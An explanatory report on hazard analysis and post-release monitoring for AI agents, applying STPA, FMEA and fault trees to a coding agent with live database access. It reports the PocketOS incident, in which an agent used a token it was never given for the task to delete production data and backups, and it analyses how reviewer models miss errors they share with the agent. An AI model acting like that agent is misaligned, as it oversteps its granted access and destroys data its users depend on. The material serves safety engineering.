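# Hazard analysis before release and monitoring after release for AI software

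## Hazards, failures and incidents in AI software

Hazard analysis examines how a product could contribute to harm, and what conditions must hold to prevent that, before the product goes into use. Monitoring after release measures the product in use to check that those conditions still hold and to catch harms that nobody foresaw. According to *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), safety engineering became a discipline around the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable design flaws. AI developers adopted its methods much later. Rismani and colleagues found no agreed definition of harm, failure or risk in the machine learning literature, so these terms need defining first.

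### A coding agent and a live database

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps its customers' records in a live database, the one its business runs on, and lets a coding agent run commands there. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over several steps. The user, one of the company's programmers, makes a request in ordinary language. The agent reads files, works out the steps and drafts commands. An automated reviewer, which is a separate program, allows or blocks each command, and the database executes those it allows. The operations team monitors the database, makes backups and restores data from them, and an outside firm stores the backups. The company is the deployer because it uses the agent in its own work. Another firm, the provider, develops and supplies the agent.

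A loss is an outcome that the people affected by a system find unacceptable. The loss to avoid here is the permanent destruction of customer data. This deliberately excludes an hour-long database outage, which would annoy customers but leave every record intact.

Now suppose the user asks for a clean-up of old test records, and the agent drafts a command that deletes the table of paying customers. The reviewer has crashed, so the command runs unchecked. The crash is a failure, because a part did not do what it should. The hazard is the state that follows, in which the database is deleting records the company still needs. If the operations team restores a good backup before the missing records harm anyone, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. If the backup is unreadable, the permanent disappearance of the records is the loss, and the event that led to it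 is an incident.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how often people or property are exposed to the hazard, whether a harmful event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage. In a hypothetical case, if an unwanted deletion happens once a year and one restoration in fifty fails, data is permanently lost about once in fifty years. This calculation is valid only if the deletion does not affect the backup, which an analyst should check.

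### Two meanings of "hazard"

The common definition in standards is wider than the one just used. ISO/IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Britain's product safety regulator, OPSS, uses the same words in its lexicon of risk and notes that they are broad, covering products, substances, processes and premises.

The narrower definition comes from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for hazards in how a system's controllers, human or automated, act on it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, if a chemical plant releases toxic material while the wind is blowing away from the nearby town, the release is a hazard even though nobody is harmed, because the plant's designers control the release but not the wind.

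Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state to prevent, because almost any state would lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings. Being too close to another aircraft is therefore a hazard, but being in flight is not, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. The standards definition does not have this requirement, so the height and speed of any aircraft count as potential sources of harm.

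This choice affects how the company can reduce risk. If the hazard is the agent's power to delete records, the company cannot remove it without giving up part of what it wanted the agent for. It can only make harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC accept that all products include hazards and call for reducing the risk repeatedly until it is tolerable. Designers should first change the product itself, then add guards, and rely on information for users last, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

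A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for a hazard to be avoided, and an analyst can derive one by negating the hazard. If the hazard is that the database deletes records the company still needs, the constraint is that the database must not delete them. A second constraint is that, if the database deletes them anyway, the operations team must notice and restore them while a good copy exists. Neither constraint requires a probability, which is useful for new software because nobody has those figures. However, a constraint alone doesn't indicate how much money to spend on it.

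The STPA sense of "hazard" is also preferable for software because the standards definition developed around things that injure people directly, such as electricity, heat and poisons, while a program mostly puts out information. The standard for risk management of medical devices lists incorrect information among its examples of hazards. Johner Institute's *Hazard and hazardous situation*, a consultancy's guide for manufacturers, notes that this causes confusion, since a wrong display can't directly harm anyone. Someone has to act on the information, and STPA includes that person in the system it analyzes. STPA also covers more kinds of harm. ISO/IEC limit harm to people's health, property and the environment, whereas Leveson and Thomas define a loss as anything the stakeholders will not accept, including a leak of private data. Unfair treatment by a hiring program can also count as a loss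 under this definition.

"Hazard" has its STPA meaning from here on. Policy documents also use the word with another meaning. *Name it to tame it*, on the OECD's website, reserves "AI incident" for events with actual harm and uses "AI hazard" for potentially harmful events. An OECD hazard therefore happens on a particular day, whereas an STPA hazard can recur on any number of days or never arise.

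### Harm without failure, failure without harm

A system can fail even when each of its parts works. The usual example, which Leveson and Thomas discuss, is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensitive sensors in the legs. The sensors also gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but it was missing from the software requirements, and the software shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had met its requirements.

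The people who wrote the requirements could fairly be said to have failed, and a step-by-step analysis of their process might list the omission as a failure mode, a particular way in which a component or process step does not do what it should. But if every accident must contain a failure somewhere, the word no longer helps anyone find hazards. An engineer who took the lander's parts one at a time and asked how each could break would probably not have considered the legs and the engine software together.

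A recent case closely resembles the running example. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent was doing a routine task when it encountered a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletion of storage volumes.

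Railway's interface executed the request as it would have executed any other. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, written by Abdelwahab, confirms that the request carried valid credentials and that deletion through this route was immediate, whereas a deletion made on the company's dashboard could be undone within 48 hours. Another user had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee pointed to the documentation, which described permanent deletion as the intended behaviour. Yet when Crane reported the problem, Railway's chief executive replied, by Crane's account, that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Because the interface worked as documented, a test against its documentation would have passed.

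Crane found that one command deleted both the data and the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The two losses were therefore not independent, and multiplying their small probabilities would not have given the chance of losing both. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also kept separate offsite copies in case of disaster.

Failures without harm are more common and attract less notice. Leveson and Thomas report that the rudder pedals of a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking. The simulator did not show the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots kept pressing. The same pedals hold up in the real aircraft. A broken pedal is a component failure, but in a simulator it only means replacing the pedal. Likewise, if the reviewer in the running example crashes and the database rejects every command until the reviewer restarts, the user loses an afternoon,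 but the customer records are no less secure.

A list of failures therefore includes some that create no hazard and omits hazards that arise without a failure. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each component can fail, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the system states to prevent. Rismani and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

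PocketOS is also awkward to classify. Abdelwahab, whose firm restored the data, reports a full recovery, and Crane, the customer who had complained the loudest, confirmed that his data had been recovered. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* disagrees, reporting that some months of data could not be fully restored. On Abdelwahab's and Crane's accounts, the event was a near miss for the loss named in the running example. It was an incident for the rental companies, some of which could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect a car. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists it as an incident, but that database accepts both harm and near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open question, and laws draw it in their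 own, narrower ways. Stating which loss is meant removes much of the difficulty.

How much harm a failure causes can depend on chance circumstances outside the software. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data.

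### The model and the product

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. The product is everything the deployer switches on: the model and its instructions, its tools and permissions, the reviewer, the logs and the people on call. Claude Opus 4.6 cannot delete anything by itself. It needed a program to execute its commands, a token it could reach and an interface that carried out deletions without delay. After the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the interface, so the same model output would now leave time to undo the damage. Techzine therefore emphasizes the infrastructure as much as the agent.

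The model still largely determines how often an agent drafts a destructive command, and the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the task. The product's boundary has to include whatever the agent can reach, which may be much more than its designers drew on their diagram. Tests of the model alone will miss much of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, observes that benchmarks, the most widespread tool for evaluating AI, do not currently measure the larger systems and workflows that models are often part of.

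### Why AI software is harder to analyse

Ordinary software has bugs and missing requirements too, as the lander shows. A language model's requirements are far less complete, because nobody has written down the right output for each input. The developer trains the model, adds instructions and tests a sample. At PocketOS, the agent's instructions, as the agent reproduced them afterwards, forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is a tool for keeping versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent surely broke the spirit of its instructions, but it is hard to say whether it broke the letter of them, and therefore whether this was a failure at all.

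An AI system may also behave quite differently under the same input conditions, as Rao and colleagues stress, so the agent may get a command right in the test and wrong later. Repeating the test many times can show how often the agent fails on the tested requests, but users will send others.

ISO/IEC ask designers to consider a product's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. The list of such uses and misuses is short for a kettle, but it has no obvious end for an agent that accepts any request in plain language. Sidhu and colleagues count unanticipated uses among the reasons why failures appear only after release.

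Finally, a supplier can change a component while the deployer changes nothing. Railway's delay was a welcome change of this kind, but a provider who replaces the model behind an agent may make an unwelcome one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to advanced AI and derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. A company could meet this constraint with a reviewer good enough for the old model, then violate it when the provider upgrades the model without being asked.

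### From a hazard to a changed design

For these reasons, hazard analysis must continue after release, in a cycle. The company's analysts identify the hazard, here the deletion of records the company still needs, and state a constraint that must hold to prevent it. They record the hazard, its causes and its owner in a hazard log, while the running system writes an event log of what it received, did and returned. The operations team follows a safety indicator, a quantity that shows whether the constraint still holds, such as the number of deletions in customer tables outside planned clean-ups. When the number rises, the team investigates, and the company changes the design in response, perhaps by holding every deletion for 48 hours. The analysts then start again, because a measure against one risk can create another, as ISO/IEC warn. For example, the delay would keep a customer's records in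 the system the day after she asked the company to erase them.

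## Failure mode analysis and fault trees

Once a company has stated its safety constraints, it has to work out how they might be violated. One long-established method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists possible failures and ranks them. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, traces FMEA to a United States military standard from 1949. Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s.

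### Filling in the table

The analyst fills in a table from left to right, starting with a function, which is something a part must do, and then listing the ways that function can fail, called failure modes. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sorts failure modes into four types, which the analyst can use as prompts: the part doesn't perform the function, performs it only partly, overdoes it, or does something unintended. For the automated reviewer in the running example, this could mean letting every command through, missing some destructive commands, blocking harmless ones, or altering a command while checking it. For each failure mode, the analyst adds the effect, the cause and the existing controls, which are whatever already prevents the cause or would reveal the failure.

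She then gives three scores from 1 to 10. Severity rates how bad the effect is, and occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection rates how likely the controls are to miss the failure, so a 10 means they will almost certainly miss it. This scale is easy to reverse by mistake, as Rismani and colleagues did in their 2022 paper and Barsalou did in one sentence. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN), from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

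Here are three rows for the coding agent, with invented scores:

| Function | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing control | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a command to remove old test records | The command names the customer table | Customer records are missing until the operations team restores them | Ambiguous table names | The reviewer checks each command | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
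| The reviewer allows or blocks each command | It crashes and commands run unchecked | A destructive command would remove customer records until the team restores them | The reviewer runs out of memory | An alarm sounds when the reviewer stops | 7 | 2 | 2 | 28 |
| The outside firm stores a backup that the team can restore | The backup is unreadable | Deleted records are gone for good | An update changed the file format | The team tries one restoration a year | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

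The company would start with the backup. It can't do much about the severity, but it can test a restoration every week instead of every year. If this lowers the detection score from 8 to 3, the RPN falls to 60.

### Two failures that score 60

A fourth row could cover the agent telling the user the wrong number of deleted test records. This failure has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 5 and a detection of 4, so its RPN is 60, the same as for the unreadable backup. However, the company could lose its customers' data if a backup is unreadable, while a wrong count might waste ten minutes of someone's time.

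Different combinations of scores often produce the same risk priority number (RPN). Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study of FMEA in two English hospitals, note that the thousand possible combinations produce only 120 different RPNs, and that 24 combinations give an RPN of 60.

More fundamentally, the scores are ordinal, so they rank things without specifying the distance between them. On the occurrence scale in the hospital study, a 5 meant once every six months, an 8 meant once a month and a 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore multiplies the rate by six. Going from 8 to 9 multiplies it by about eight but raises the RPN by only 12.5%.

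Since only the order matters on such a scale, the company could relabel the top severity 20 instead of 10 without changing what the scale means. The backup would then have an RPN of 120, and the tie would disappear. The company can't learn much about its failures from a ranking that depends on arbitrary labels. Shebl and colleagues also show that a one-point change in a score can raise the RPN by very different amounts. Scores of 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both give 192, but adding one point to severity, the first score, raises the RPN to 256 in the first case and 216 in the second.

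Multiplication makes sense with actual probabilities and costs, because the chance of a failure, times the chance that the controls miss it, times its cost, gives an expected loss. But the occurrence scale is closer to a logarithm, since each step multiplies the failure rate by some factor, and logarithms should be added. Adding the scores gives 15 for the backup and 12 for the miscount, which at least puts them in the right order. However, addition would be justified only if a step meant the same factor on all three scales, and people don't design the scales that way.

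People also disagree about the scores. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, the scorers differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of 34 failure modes. They settled the differences in a meeting.

### Action priority and its limits

The car industry has moved towards a lookup table called action priority. According to Barsalou, it was introduced in the handbook that the American and German industry bodies jointly published in 2019, and it gives severity the most weight and detection the least. A team must act on a High rating or record a strong reason why the current controls suffice. It should act on a Medium rating or give a reason for not acting, and may leave a Low one alone. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard.

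Action priority separates some failures that have the same RPN. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 10, 6, 2 and 2, 6, 10 both give an RPN of 120, but the table rates the life-threatening failure High and the barely noticeable one Low. The table does not separate the backup from the miscount, because it rates both Low. This is defensible because a bad backup is rare and a weekly test would reveal it. However, a one-point increase in occurrence would change the backup's rating. With severity 10 and detection 3, an occurrence of 3 is rated Low and an occurrence of 4 is rated High.

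Barsalou also used 10,000 simulated combinations of scores to check whether the newer method saves work. Acting on every RPN of at least 100 required 5,141 actions. Acting only on High ratings required 3,199, but including Medium ratings raised the total to 5,275. The simulation spread the scores evenly from 1 to 10. Real teams' scores are unlikely to be so even, so the size of the saving will vary.

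A simpler alternative is to sort by severity and use occurrence and detection only to break ties. The radiotherapy study did this alongside the RPN. By RPN, unnecessary breathing coaching (severity 5, RPN 400) ranked above staff overriding a failed dose check (severity 9, RPN 360). Sorting by severity reverses them, and it would also put the unreadable backup above the miscount. The drawback is that a team could spend its whole budget on catastrophes that will almost never happen. This objection is weaker for AI software, where such low probabilities are usually guesses.

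### Where an occurrence score could come from

For the backup, the company can count how many past restorations failed. For a model released last week, there is nothing to count.

Collections of published faults can help an analyst fill in the "cause" column of a failure mode analysis. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building or running agents into 34 types. The most common root causes were mismatches in data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the agent depends on (21.9%). These percentages are shares of reported faults, and they can't be converted into failure rates because nobody knows how many runs succeeded. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications.

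Experienced staff could estimate the rate instead, but the hospital study gives reason to be cautious about their estimates, too. Shebl and colleagues found little relationship between the teams' probability scores and how often the same failures appeared in the hospitals' incident database. The teams expected most of their failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The database held only 22 relevant incidents from three years, and hospital staff surely don't report everything, so the teams may have been more accurate than the comparison suggests. But they also overlooked omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure.

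The remaining way to estimate how often the agent drafts a destructive command is testing. If it drafts none in 3,000 independent trial runs, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, provided users' requests resemble the trials. Logs from the previous model can supply realistic requests, although the old model's error rate may not carry over to the new one. It would be sensible to enter a range of occurrence scores rather than a single score, and to check whether the priority changes within that range. If it does, as it would for a severity of 10 and an occurrence between 2 and 4, the team should treat the failure as High priority until it has better figures.

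### FMEA on AI products

The list of failure modes may be worth having even if the scores are poor. The 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues is a good test of this, because they used standard FMEA to look for social and ethical problems in a text-to-image model, which the method was never designed to do. They drew on workshops with 15 professional artists, interviews with 8 people who develop or evaluate such models, and public documents. They applied both FMEA and STPA to three separate scopes: how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the model with other models in a product, and how an artist uses the result.

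Data preparation consisted of six filtering steps, such as removing sensitive records, adult images and non-English text. The analysts found 22 failure modes, 12 of which had clear social or ethical implications. Some were familiar, such as a filter letting adult content through, which may lead the model to generate sexual images of people who never consented.

A less familiar failure involved the language filter, which might remove English words that are new or that only certain social groups use. The model would then never learn those words. Since new words often come from historically marginalised groups, artists from these groups could find that the product doesn't work for them. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this failure discussed for text-to-image products. The analysts found it by asking what each filter might remove by mistake. Testing the finished model would probably not have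 revealed it unless someone had thought to try such words.

The analysis of product integration covered a filter on the prompts, the model itself and a filter on the generated images. There were 14 failure modes. Some were purely technical, such as slow generation. Others would affect people unequally, such as a filter that follows one group's norms and works badly for everyone else. The third scope, a filmmaker using the product to draw up a storyboard, added 11 more, including an artist being unable to enter prompts in their native language.

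In data preparation, the analysts recorded six cases each of a filter doing nothing, too little and too much, plus four unintended behaviours. These counts mean little, because six filters and a fixed set of prompts will produce about that many entries for almost any product. The analysts also judged for themselves which failures were new, and they call the work a proof of concept. The sample rows in the main text list functions, effects, causes and controls but no scores, so the study supports FMEA as a way of listing failures but provides no evidence on whether the ranking works.

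The analysis was fairly quick, taking the lead author 10 to 12 hours for each scope. Even so, people may not find the time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month hospital trial, staff proposed 19 topics, completed 8, and abandoned 7 because participants were too busy.

Language models might help experts list failure modes. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had medical physicists, quality assurance engineers and software developers use four language models to propose failure modes for a radiotherapy planning tool. The aim was to supplement the experts' analysis, which takes a lot of time and depends heavily on their experience.

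More recent work adapts the table to language-model products and agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that adds planning and action failures for agents, and communication failures where several agents work together. It also lists an observable signal for each failure mode, which helps the operations team decide what to measure after release.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, instead use FMEA after release, to sort what the monitors find. They replace detection with exposure, meaning how widely a failure spreads and how long it lasts. This makes sense because a monitor has already detected every failure on the list. In 220 simulated runs of an auditing agent, their rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 serious ones to people. But the monitors couldn't distinguish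 documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the agent's stages fitted together obscured the difference. The reduced workload therefore doesn't show that people would see the errors that matter. Four of the five authors work for Reins AI, which has a commercial interest in such monitoring.

### Fault trees

Each row of an FMEA covers one failure at a time, and Barsalou lists the neglect of combined events among the method's weaknesses. In the backup row, for example, the severity of 10 assumes that someone has deleted the records. An unreadable backup does no harm by itself, so an analyst who scored it that way might give it a severity of 2. The RPN would then fall from 160 to 32, and the company might never test its backups.

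A fault tree handles combinations explicitly. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up method. A fault tree works from the top down. The analyst starts with the event to avoid, asks what could bring it about, and repeats the question for each answer until she reaches events whose probability she can estimate. She joins the events with gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For the running example, the tree could look like this:

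- Permanent destruction of customer data (AND)
  - The database executes a destructive command (AND)
    - The agent drafts a destructive command
    - The reviewer does not stop it (OR)
      - The reviewer is down and commands run unchecked
      - The reviewer misjudges the command
  - The operations team cannot restore the data

If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities under an AND gate. Under an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does *not* occur and subtracts the product from one. For example, if the reviewer is down 1% of the time and misjudges 9% of destructive commands, the chance that it doesn't stop a given destructive command is 1 − 0.99 × 0.91, or about 10%.

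Suppose one in every thousand commands that the agent drafts is destructive. The probability that a command is destructive and gets past the reviewer is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. If the agent drafts 10,000 commands a month, the database will execute about one destructive command a month. If one restoration in fifty fails, as assumed earlier, the company will permanently lose data about once every fifty months. The tree makes it easy to see which improvement would help most, and the company can later check the result against its logs, which it couldn't do with an RPN.

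### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The figure of 0.0001 depends on the agent and the reviewer making mistakes independently. Suppose a table called "trial_accounts" holds records of paying customers who signed up through a free trial. The agent mistakes it for test data because of its name, and the reviewer, another language model, makes the same mistake for the same reason.

If half of the agent's destructive commands rest on misunderstandings that the reviewer shares, the reviewer will miss all of that half and 10% of the rest:

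0.001 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.00055

The database would then execute five or six destructive commands a month instead of one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The fault tree should show the shared misunderstanding as a separate event that leads to execution without passing through the reviewer's AND gate, because the reviewer does not protect against it.

The company could easily fail to notice this. It may have measured the 10% by having its engineers write destructive commands and counting how many the reviewer allowed, but those commands would not have reflected the agent's misunderstanding. The reviewer misses 55% of the agent's own destructive commands. If the company had measured that rate, it could have multiplied it by 0.001 and gotten the right answer without assuming independence.

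Adding another reviewer of the same kind would not help much. If a second model also misses 10% of ordinary mistakes and shares the same misunderstandings, the probability falls only from 0.00055 to 0.000505. The probability will stay above 0.0005 however many such reviewers the company adds.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using a reviewer model from another provider is therefore a reasonable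 precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will make different mistakes, and shared errors could become more common as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. This closely resembles what happens with "trial_accounts". However, the study tested multiple-choice questions, not database commands, and its 60% figure measures how often two models agree *once both are wrong*. The fault tree requires the probability that the reviewer is wrong when the agent is.

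More recent studies have found correlated errors among models that judge other models' work. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. By the usual formula, the ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different type of automated judge, and found that their errors were correlated as well. The study lists possible causes both in the models (shared training and overly literal reading) and outside them (unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters).

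It would be wrong to put the 0.21 straight into the tree, because correlations behave oddly when one of the errors is rare. Suppose the reviewer judges 10% of all commands wrongly, and let r be the correlation between its errors and the agent's. The probability that both are wrong about the same command is then

0.001 × 0.1 + r × √(0.001 × 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.9)

This equals 0.00055 when r is about 0.05. Even a correlation that small, which most people would dismiss as negligible, makes the joint error more than five times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent. A correlation of 0.21 isn't possible here, because r would be no more than 0.095 even if the reviewer missed every destructive command.

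One response is to add a check that works differently. For example, the database could block the deletion of any table that contains a customer who paid within the past month. This rule would work even if the table had a misleading name, but it has its own gaps, such as customers who pay once a year.

The company should also measure the overlap by running the agent's own destructive commands past the reviewer. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. At one destructive command per thousand, the agent has to draft about 50,000 commands to supply fifty examples. Until then, the company knows only that the probability lies between 0.0001, if the errors are independent, and 0.001, if the reviewer misses everything the agent gets wrong. For a loss this serious, it should plan for the higher figure and design the rest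 of the system as if there were no reviewer.

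## Unsafe control actions and system-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. It holds that losses happen when the people and programs that direct a system do so inadequately, and that a broken part is only one possible reason. STPA can therefore handle a case in which an agent mistakes "trial_accounts" for test data and a reviewer agrees with it, even though neither has broken down. According to *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), Nancy Leveson of MIT developed the underlying theory in the early 2000s from control theory, the study of how feedback keeps a process on course.

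Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The region relies on car ferries. When the ferries sailed, the device worked as its designers intended and disabled the parked cars, because they were moving with their engines off. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

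Engineers traditionally study the parts of a machine one at a time and combine the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if each part operates independently, behaves the same alone as in the whole and stays out of feedback loops, and if the interactions are simple enough to examine in pairs. A coding agent constantly violates the condition about feedback loops, because it reads the database that it changes and chooses its next command based on the result.

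### Losses and hazards

The first of STPA's four steps is to name the losses and hazards. In the running example, the main loss is the permanent destruction of customer data. The analyst adds a second loss, the exposure of personal data that customers had asked the company to erase. With this loss included, she can't make the system safe by forbidding all deletion.

She then writes down three hazards and gives each a short name:

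- *Wrongful deletion*: the system is deleting or overwriting records that the company still needs.
- *Unrepaired deletion*: needed records are missing from the live database and nobody is restoring them.
- *Overdue erasure*: the system still holds personal records that it should have erased.

Data can be destroyed if it is wrongly deleted and not restored, and exposed if it is erased too late, for instance if an intruder copies the database. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with no more than seven to ten hazards and describing the whole system in each. "The reviewer crashes" doesn't belong on the list because it is a possible cause, and an analyst who starts from causes she already knows is likely to overlook others.

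### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a control algorithm, which determines what commands it sends, and a process model, which contains its assumptions about the process. Leveson and Thomas call these assumptions "beliefs", whether the controller is a pilot or a brake computer.

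An AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out. The coding agent controls the database, while the user controls the agent:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The agent | Request work, stop the agent | The agent's summary of what it did |
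| Agent | The database | Read, change or delete records | Table names, the records it reads, error messages |
| Reviewer | The agent's access to the database | Allow or block a command | The text of the command |
| Operations team | The database and its backups | Make a backup, restore one, cut off the agent's access | Alarms, notices that a backup has finished |

To check whether the feedback is sufficient, the analyst asks what each controller is responsible for, what information it needs to do that, and how it could get that information. The reviewer is responsible for blocking the deletion of needed records, but it receives only the text of the command, so it has to infer from a table's name whether the table holds such records, just as the agent does. The operations team is notified when a backup has finished, but the notice doesn't show whether the backup can be restored. The user depends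 on the agent's own account of its work.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss recommend a checklist from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A controller needs a goal, the ability to affect the process, a model of the process and a way of observing its state. The reviewer has a goal and can block commands, but it can't observe the database. A company could improve the reviewer's judgement without correcting this.

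The diagram shows which commands and information can pass between the controllers. It does not show whether anyone obeys a command or whether the feedback is accurate, which the analyst examines in later steps. It leaves out most technical detail at first, so the analyst can draw it before anyone has chosen the software.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command or decision that leads to a hazard in some context. For each control action, the analyst considers four possibilities: the controller does not give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The last applies only to actions that take time. Each cell in the table below describes a context in which the action would be unsafe, followed by the hazard.

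| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes records | A customer has asked for erasure and the deadline is passing (overdue erasure) | The table holds records of paying customers (wrongful deletion) | The agent is moving records to a new table and deletes the old one before the copy is complete (wrongful deletion) | A clean-up job continues after removing the last test record (wrongful deletion) |
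| The reviewer blocks a command | The command would delete needed records (wrongful deletion) | The command would carry out an erasure that a customer requested (overdue erasure) | The database has already begun to execute the command (wrongful deletion) | Not applicable, because blocking is a single decision |
| The operations team restores a backup | Needed records are missing (unrepaired deletion) | The live database holds newer records, which the backup would overwrite (wrongful deletion) | The last good backup expired before the team began (unrepaired deletion) | The team stops before every table is back (unrepaired deletion) |

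Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. An example is "the agent gives a delete command while the table holds records of paying customers, which is a wrongful deletion". The context is essential because a command that was unsafe in every context should not be in the design at all. The context must also describe the actual state of the system. "The agent deletes a table that it believes to be test data" would be a mistake, because the belief explains the action, and analysts look for explanations in the next step.

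The analyst keeps an unsafe control action in the analysis even if a safeguard exists. The agent's deletion of a customer table stays in although the reviewer may block it, because the reviewer may fail and the agent should not issue such a command in any case. In FMEA, by contrast, a good detection score can move the same event far down the list.

The restoration row is perhaps the most useful of the three. Most plans list restoring a backup only as a remedy, but a team that restores last night's backup over a live database will destroy everything customers have entered since.

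### Loss scenarios

Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe control action could occur. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons: the controller fails physically, its control algorithm is flawed, it receives an unsafe command from another controller, or its process model is wrong. A process model can be wrong because the feedback is incorrect, late, or never arrives, because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, or because the design doesn't include the feedback.

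Thomas (2024) attributes the crash of the Mars lander to a wrong process model, since the false touchdown signal caused the computer to treat the craft as being on the ground. People can have wrong process models too. Leveson and Thomas discuss an airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the landing was soft and there was a strong crosswind, the switches did not register the weight on its wheels, so the software kept the thrust reversers closed. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft accelerated towards an embankment.

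In one scenario, the agent deletes a customer table because it misinterprets the table's name, "trial_accounts", even though that feedback is correct. In another, the agent is connected to the live database but takes it for a test copy, because the database's replies don't identify which one it is. Both scenarios lead to the same command, but they need different remedies, since renaming the table would help only in the first.

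The agent deletes the old table too early for a different reason. It orders a copy, receives no error message and assumes the copy is complete. Leveson and Thomas describe this as a common flaw in control algorithms, in which the controller assumes an earlier command succeeded and has no feedback to correct that assumption.

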